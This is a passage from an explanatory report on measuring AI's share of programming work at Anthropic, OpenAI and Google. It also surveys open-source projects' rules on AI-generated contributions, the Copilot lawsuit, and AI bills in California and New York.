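In September Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a different measure of AI's share of the work, an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude carries out. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, chat messages and documents, and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude rated each task on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

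By this measure, Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from general instructions while a person supervised. More than 90% of the work involved at least collaboration with AI, and none of it was fully autonomous.

The index doesn't depend on how productive engineers feel, but it does depend on a model's judgment of how much its own model family contributed. The result also isn't a measure of speed. If the 26% were a share of working time, and Claude's part took people no time, the staff would finish the same work 1.35 times as fast (1 divided by 0.74). Any further gain would have to come from work that people still directed, which was probably nearly all of the work in March, when engineers estimated a fourfold gain.

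In October, METR, an outside organization, assessed AI's effect on Anthropic's research and saw some of the underlying evidence. Much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure what to conclude from it.

### Amodei's forecast

On March 10, 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it within a year. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, publicly disagreed that month and suggested 20% to 30%.

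The six months ended in September 2025. In October, the developers in Sonar's survey said that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code, less than half of Amodei's 90% even with assisted code included. In January 2026, Hansson was still far below 90%, and even Karpathy reported only 80%.

Amodei's forecast was too early even for Anthropic. Claude's share of the company's merged code was above 80% in May 2026, and the filing's figure of over 90% is for September 2026, a year after the deadline. When Anthropic's leaders said publicly that Claude wrote 90% or more of its code, they were including scripts and experiments that never reached the main codebase. Still, many of the engineers who dismissed the forecast were wrong about the direction, since Claude's share rose from the low single digits when Claude Code came out to more than 80% in about 15 months.

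The forecast was also vague about what it would mean for programmers. If a programmer writes 100 lines a day by hand and an agent adds 900 lines of tests and dashboards, AI writes 90% of the code, but the programmer does as much programming as before.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google have released figures on AI use and output, but little on what their engineers believe. In October 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. A year later OpenAI reported that nearly all of its engineers used its coding agent, Codex, and that they merged 70% more pull requests each week. This gain is close to the 67% that Anthropic reported and has the same weaknesses.

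OpenAI's safety framework, as revised in April 2025, may also depend on staff opinion. A model reaches the framework's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Nobody can observe this effect directly, so one obvious way to judge it is to ask the researchers.

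## Open-source rules and public policy

Open-source maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project, have written their opinions of AI into public rules and often give their reasons, whereas engineers at the AI laboratories mostly give their opinions in private polls. Most of these rules cover code and bug reports that strangers send in, so they are good evidence of what maintainers think of those contributions but weaker evidence of what they think of AI as a tool for their own work.

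### Judging AI by what arrives

A programmer who uses an agent on her own code deals with its mistakes herself. Lefkowitz's formula assumes that one person writes the request, waits and checks the result. If she sends the result to an open-source project unchecked, a maintainer has to check it. Suppose that contributors spend five minutes on each change an agent writes, a maintainer spends 30 minutes reviewing it, and one change in ten is good enough to accept. Each accepted change then takes the contributors 50 minutes and the maintainers five hours, so the two groups could disagree about AI even if both described their experience accurately.

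Like forum readers, maintainers see a lopsided sample, because a few careless AI users can send most of the changes. Changes that careful programmers make with AI may not look AI-assisted, so maintainers don't credit AI for them.

Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *To Ban or not to Ban*, collected the rules of 67 projects and the discussions behind them. Maintainers of Metasploit, a security-testing tool, described AI-assisted submissions that were "well-formatted, looked really neat, and did nothing it said it did". Stack Overflow's volunteers had met the same problem in 2022, when they could no longer spot wrong answers by how they looked. Other maintainers objected to exchanging review comments with a contributor who simply pasted them into a chatbot.

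AI-generated code from project insiders can also cause disputes. A member of the steering committee of Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, submitted 19,000 lines generated with Claude Code. In response, more than 80 developers signed a petition to ban AI-assisted contributions.

Outright bans on AI contributions are less common than the debate over them suggests. Yang and colleagues classed 14 of the 67 projects as prohibiting AI contributions and 40 as allowing them on conditions such as disclosure or human review. The other 13 applied their ordinary quality standards whether or not a contributor had used AI. These shares don't represent open source as a whole because the study included only projects with explicit rules. The researchers found 37 such projects among the 800 most-starred on GitHub and 30 more by following links.

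### Projects that ban AI contributions

Gentoo, a version of Linux maintained by volunteers, was an early example. Its council voted unanimously on April 14, 2024, to forbid anything made with the help of AI language tools, as Górny (2024) announced in *AI policy approved*. According to heise online's *Gentoo Linux bans AI code*, Górny objected on grounds of copyright, quality and ethics, including the industry's energy use and treatment of workers. He accepted that language models could help people who knew what they were doing, but doubted that every contributor did. The council agreed to reconsider if someone identified a tool that raised none of these concerns.

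A month later the operating system NetBSD adopted a narrower rule, quoted in NetBSD's *Adds the current policy on LLM generated code to the website* (2024). NetBSD already barred "tainted" code, meaning someone else's code submitted without checking its license. It now presumes that AI-generated code is tainted unless its core team approves the code in writing. Hackaday's *NetBSD Bans AI Generated Code From Commits* (2024) traced the rule to concern that code under an incompatible license could end up in NetBSD. That concern would apply even to a model that never made a programming mistake, so the ban shows little about what NetBSD's developers think AI can do.

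The programming language Zig has the broadest rules. Its *Code of Conduct* prohibits AI-written code and prose, as well as using language models to find bugs, translate messages or correct spelling. In the project's own spaces, contributors may not discuss using chatbots.

Cro (2026) explained in *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban* that reviewing a newcomer's first change often takes longer than writing it yourself. The project still reviews these changes because some newcomers become trusted, productive contributors. He compared this to poker, where you play the person, not the cards.

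Suppose that helping a newcomer takes three hours more than doing the work yourself, and that one newcomer in ten stays and eventually saves the team 60 hours. Helping a newcomer then saves six hours on average, twice the extra time spent. If only one in 30 of those who rely on AI stays, the average saving falls to two hours and the project loses time by helping them, even if their first changes are correct.

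Cro supplied no figures of this kind, and the ban depends on his impression that AI users are less promising contributors. He based that impression on submissions to Zig, including changes that didn't compile and first contributions of 10,000 lines. Some contributors denied using AI, but the mistakes in their replies gave them away. He also wrote that these cases were misuse and not "all that AI is", and that Zig could adopt the rule because it had plenty of other contributors.

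### Rules that hold a person responsible

The maintainers of LLVM, a toolkit for building compilers, saw more AI-assisted nuisance contributions during 2025, according to LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*. In January 2026 they adopted a formal policy that lets contributors use any tool but requires them to read everything it produces before asking anyone else to, answer questions about it, and label contributions with substantial AI-generated content. Agents may not post in the project's spaces without human approval.

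LLVM's policy requires a contribution to be worth more to the project than the time needed to review it. LLVM calls contributions that fail this test "extractive" because they take up maintainers' time. The policy also forbids using AI on issues set aside for beginners. These issues are rarely urgent and are meant to teach newcomers the code, so when an agent fixes one, a newcomer loses a chance to learn.

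LLVM lists METR's 2025 trial among the sources that informed its policy, which makes the policy a clear case of evidence about developers informing a rule. The trial's influence was probably small. It timed experienced developers working on their own projects, and did not measure how much work strangers' AI-written changes create for reviewers. LLVM doesn't quote the 19% slowdown or any other figure from the trial. LLVM's own experience in 2025 is a better argument for the policy, and it still holds if newer tools speed developers up, as METR's later data suggest.

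Opinion within the project mattered more. LLVM's developers debated the policy, including an earlier version called "start small, no slop", in several long threads. The project's council announced on LLVM's discussion forum that it had accepted the final version after finding "broad community support".

The Linux kernel's rules on AI-generated code began at a meeting of its maintainers in late 2025. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that they agreed to require a person to be accountable for every change, to discourage purely machine-generated submissions and to have contributors disclose their tools. The resulting document came out with Linux 7.0. Kernel contributors sign each change to certify that they have the right to submit it, and the Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from signing because only people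 can legally certify this.

The kernel's rules address Torvalds's earlier complaints about trivial fixes and reports of bugs that did not exist. Anyone using AI to look for bugs has to try to reproduce any nontrivial bug, write and test a fix, and disclose whatever they couldn't check. The AI assistant must never send the report itself.

Disclosure has been harder to maintain. At first, contributors had to name the model they had used in an "Assisted-by" tag. In July 2026, Brauner (2026) replaced the model's name with "LLM" in *coding-assistants* because the names gave software companies free advertising and reviewers little information. In the discussion of that change, the maintainer of the kernel's documentation noted that at least one colleague was deleting the tags, which seems to undermine the policy. By November the kernel's published page no longer mentioned the tag, although it still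 referred readers to separate guidelines on generated content. A count based on these tags would miss more AI-assisted changes in some parts of the kernel than in others.

### curl's bug reports

Maintainers of curl, the download tool, changed their assessment of AI within weeks when the contributions changed. Security reports take priority over other work, and curl used to pay for valid ones through a bug bounty. During 2025 it received so many reports of invented vulnerabilities that it stopped the payments at the end of January 2026. Stenberg still thought AI had some use in finding bugs. He knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*.

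In March curl returned to HackerOne, the platform that had previously handled its reports, and junk reports had nearly stopped. Stenberg wrote in April, in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and that almost all of them involved some use of AI. Between 15% and 16% described confirmed vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024, and many others described ordinary bugs. When asked what curl had done differently, Stenberg, who posts as bagder (2026), answered, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed".

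Curl said it ended its bounty because money tempted people to make up problems, so ending the payments probably drove some of them away. Better tools still look like the main reason reports improved. When Stenberg asked on social media whether other projects had noticed the same trend, people from more than two dozen said they had, including the Linux kernel, Firefox and Python. Those projects are unlikely to have all stopped paying for reports in the same few weeks. Stenberg called the poll unscientific, and projects that hadn't noticed a change had less reason to answer.

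Good reports also take work to handle. If a project goes from ten reports a week to 20, and three of the 20 are real vulnerabilities, its maintainers have three urgent repairs to make and 17 other reports to read. Stenberg, who had earlier complained that AI reports were worthless, came to worry that there were too many good ones. He expected curl to publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026, a record, and predicted that some projects wouldn't cope without more maintainers.

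### Whether bans make sense

The projects' reasons suggest which rules might change as models improve.

| Project | Rule and date | Main reason | Would better AI remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentoo | Ban, April 2024 | Copyright, quality, ethics | Only the concern about quality |
| NetBSD | Ban without written approval, May 2024 | Licensing | No |
| Zig | Ban, explained in April 2026 | Finding long-term contributors | Partly |
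| LLVM | Human review and labels, January 2026 | Reviewers' time | Partly |
| Linux kernel | Human sign-off, 2026 | Legal responsibility | No |
| curl | End of payments for reports, January 2026 | Invented bugs | It largely has |

The best argument for banning AI-written contributions is that it saves maintainers from deciding each case. A project with a ban can close an obviously AI-written change at once, while LLVM's reviewers have to look at it before they can judge whether it was worth reviewing. A ban also prevents a licensing problem that is hard to fix later, since removing copied code after several years means rewriting the code that depends on it.

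The common objection that nobody can reliably detect AI is a serious problem for NetBSD's rule but a weaker one for Zig's. One undetected copy is enough to cause the harm NetBSD wants to prevent. Cro thought the objection missed the point in Zig's case, because the project is choosing people to work with for years, and someone who can't explain their own code will eventually be found out.

The main drawback of a ban is weaker security. Attackers can use the same tools to look for holes, and Stenberg expected them to find many before the projects could fix them. By banning the use of language models to find bugs, Zig gives up a kind of help that curl now receives in quantity. A project could refuse AI-generated changes but accept AI-assisted bug reports, and at least one seems to have done so. Immich, a program for storing photos, asks people not to submit AI-generated changes, according to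 the directory Open Source Says No, yet someone from Immich was among those who confirmed that AI-assisted bug reports had improved.

Bans can also apply only to outsiders. Meilisearch, which sells a search engine with AI features, bars AI-generated content from external contributions, but the rule doesn't limit its own developers' use of AI. Such a ban is a way to manage contributions from strangers and doesn't show that the people who wrote it are skeptical of AI.

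GitHub now lets maintainers restrict proposed changes to people they have already added to a project. Chiang (2026) argued in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* that this helps with the volume of contributions but not with trust. In two of the worst recent attacks on open-source software, the xz backdoor and the Shai-Hulud worm, the malicious releases came from developer accounts that other people already trusted.

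In 2026 some projects loosened their rules on AI while others tightened them. The computer emulator QEMU had banned AI-generated code in 2025 because it was unclear who owned it. Its developers expected to revise the ban, writing in QEMU's *docs* that it was "best to start strict and safe, then relax". In May 2026 Bonzini proposed allowing AI for tests, documentation, mechanical changes and bug fixes of up to 20 lines (*docs/devel*, 2026). He argued that the tools had improved and that projects accepting AI-assisted code had not run into serious legal trouble. Larger changes to core code would still need a maintainer's agreement in advance, because copied code there would be harder to remove.

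Peter Maydell, another QEMU developer, asked why a single maintainer should be able to waive a limit meant to protect the whole project from copied code. He was least keen on AI-written documentation, because code has to compile and pass tests, but only a human reader can catch an error in a manual. Michael Tsirkin replied that AI was a great help to people whose first language isn't English. Zig handles the same difficulty by inviting people to post in their own language.

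GCC, another compiler project, became more restrictive. Rudra, in *GCC Compiler Bans AI Code Contribution But Sensibly*, reports that GCC barred most AI-written code in 2026 but still allowed test cases and small, clearly marked changes. Its rule is nearly the same as QEMU's proposal, though the two projects reached their positions differently. Codeberg, a nonprofit code host that Zig uses, went further and excluded projects written largely with generative AI. Ronacher (2026), in *Codeberg Divides*, accepted that Codeberg's members had the right to decide this, but argued that a host should be predictable and reasonably neutral toward the software it stores. A project's ban affects people who want to contribute to it, but Codeberg's rule also affects programmers who never asked anyone to review their code.

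In November the maintainers of ESLint, a tool that checks JavaScript code for mistakes, ended the program that paid contributors. In *ESLint Ends Paid Contributor Program as AI Upends Open Source Collaboration*, Gooding (2026) connected this with tighter rules at Rust, curl and the game engine Godot. Gooding wrote for Socket, which has an interest in the subject because it sells protection against malicious open-source code.

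### The Copilot lawsuit

Most open-source licenses let anyone reuse code if they keep the author's name and the license text. In November 2022 several anonymous programmers brought a proposed class action against GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in federal court in California, arguing that Copilot reproduced open-source code without those notices. One of their lawyers, Matthew Butterick, is also a programmer.

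In the summer of 2024 the judge, Jon Tigar, dismissed the claim that Copilot unlawfully removed copyright information, because the programmers had not shown that it produced identical copies of their work. He let stand the claims that the companies had broken the terms of open-source licenses. That September he allowed the programmers to appeal on whether the law requires an identical copy, and paused the rest of the case during the appeal. By then the case had run for nearly two years without a ruling on whether training a model on open-source code breaks its license.

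Projects made their own guesses about the legal risk. QEMU's original ban cited the lack of a "settled legal foundation", and Bonzini's proposal treated the absence of serious trouble as reassuring. That is fairly weak evidence, since a dispute could take years to surface. Bonzini also pointed out that even an unfounded dispute would be a long distraction for volunteers without a company's lawyers.

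### Legislation

Programmers were active on both sides of California's SB 1047, the 2024 bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. Open-source groups, including Mozilla, feared that the bill would discourage companies from releasing models for anyone to download and modify. A company that publishes a model can't shut down copies on other people's computers, and it might have been held responsible for changes that other people made.

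The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, amended it in response. The new version no longer required developers to be able to shut down copies of a model outside their control, and a company that spent less than $10 million modifying someone else's model would not count as its developer. The open-source developers' influence is documented, because the text changed in the way they had asked and Wiener credited their concerns.

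In September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom urging him to sign California's SB 1047. They warned of severe risks from AI, including help with making biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure. Newsom vetoed the bill at the end of the month. In his veto message, he objected that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone was using them in high-risk settings, which was not the open-source groups' main complaint. The open-source groups may have contributed to the veto, but so may the large companies and investors who lobbied against the bill, and the message does not show whose arguments influenced him.

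The employees' side came closer to its aims a year later, when Newsom signed SB 53. The law requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and protects employees who report serious dangers. AI company staff had publicly demanded such protection in 2024 and may have influenced the law, though legislators had other reasons to protect whistleblowers.

Assemblymember Alex Bores, a computer scientist who worked in the technology industry before entering politics, co-sponsored New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. His background may explain why he took up the subject, but it isn't evidence that programmers as a group shaped the law.

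The engineers who entered these debates argued about catastrophic risks and the freedom to publish models. Most surveys of programmers were about whether coding agents save time, which had little bearing on bills that covered models based on their cost or the computing power used to train them.
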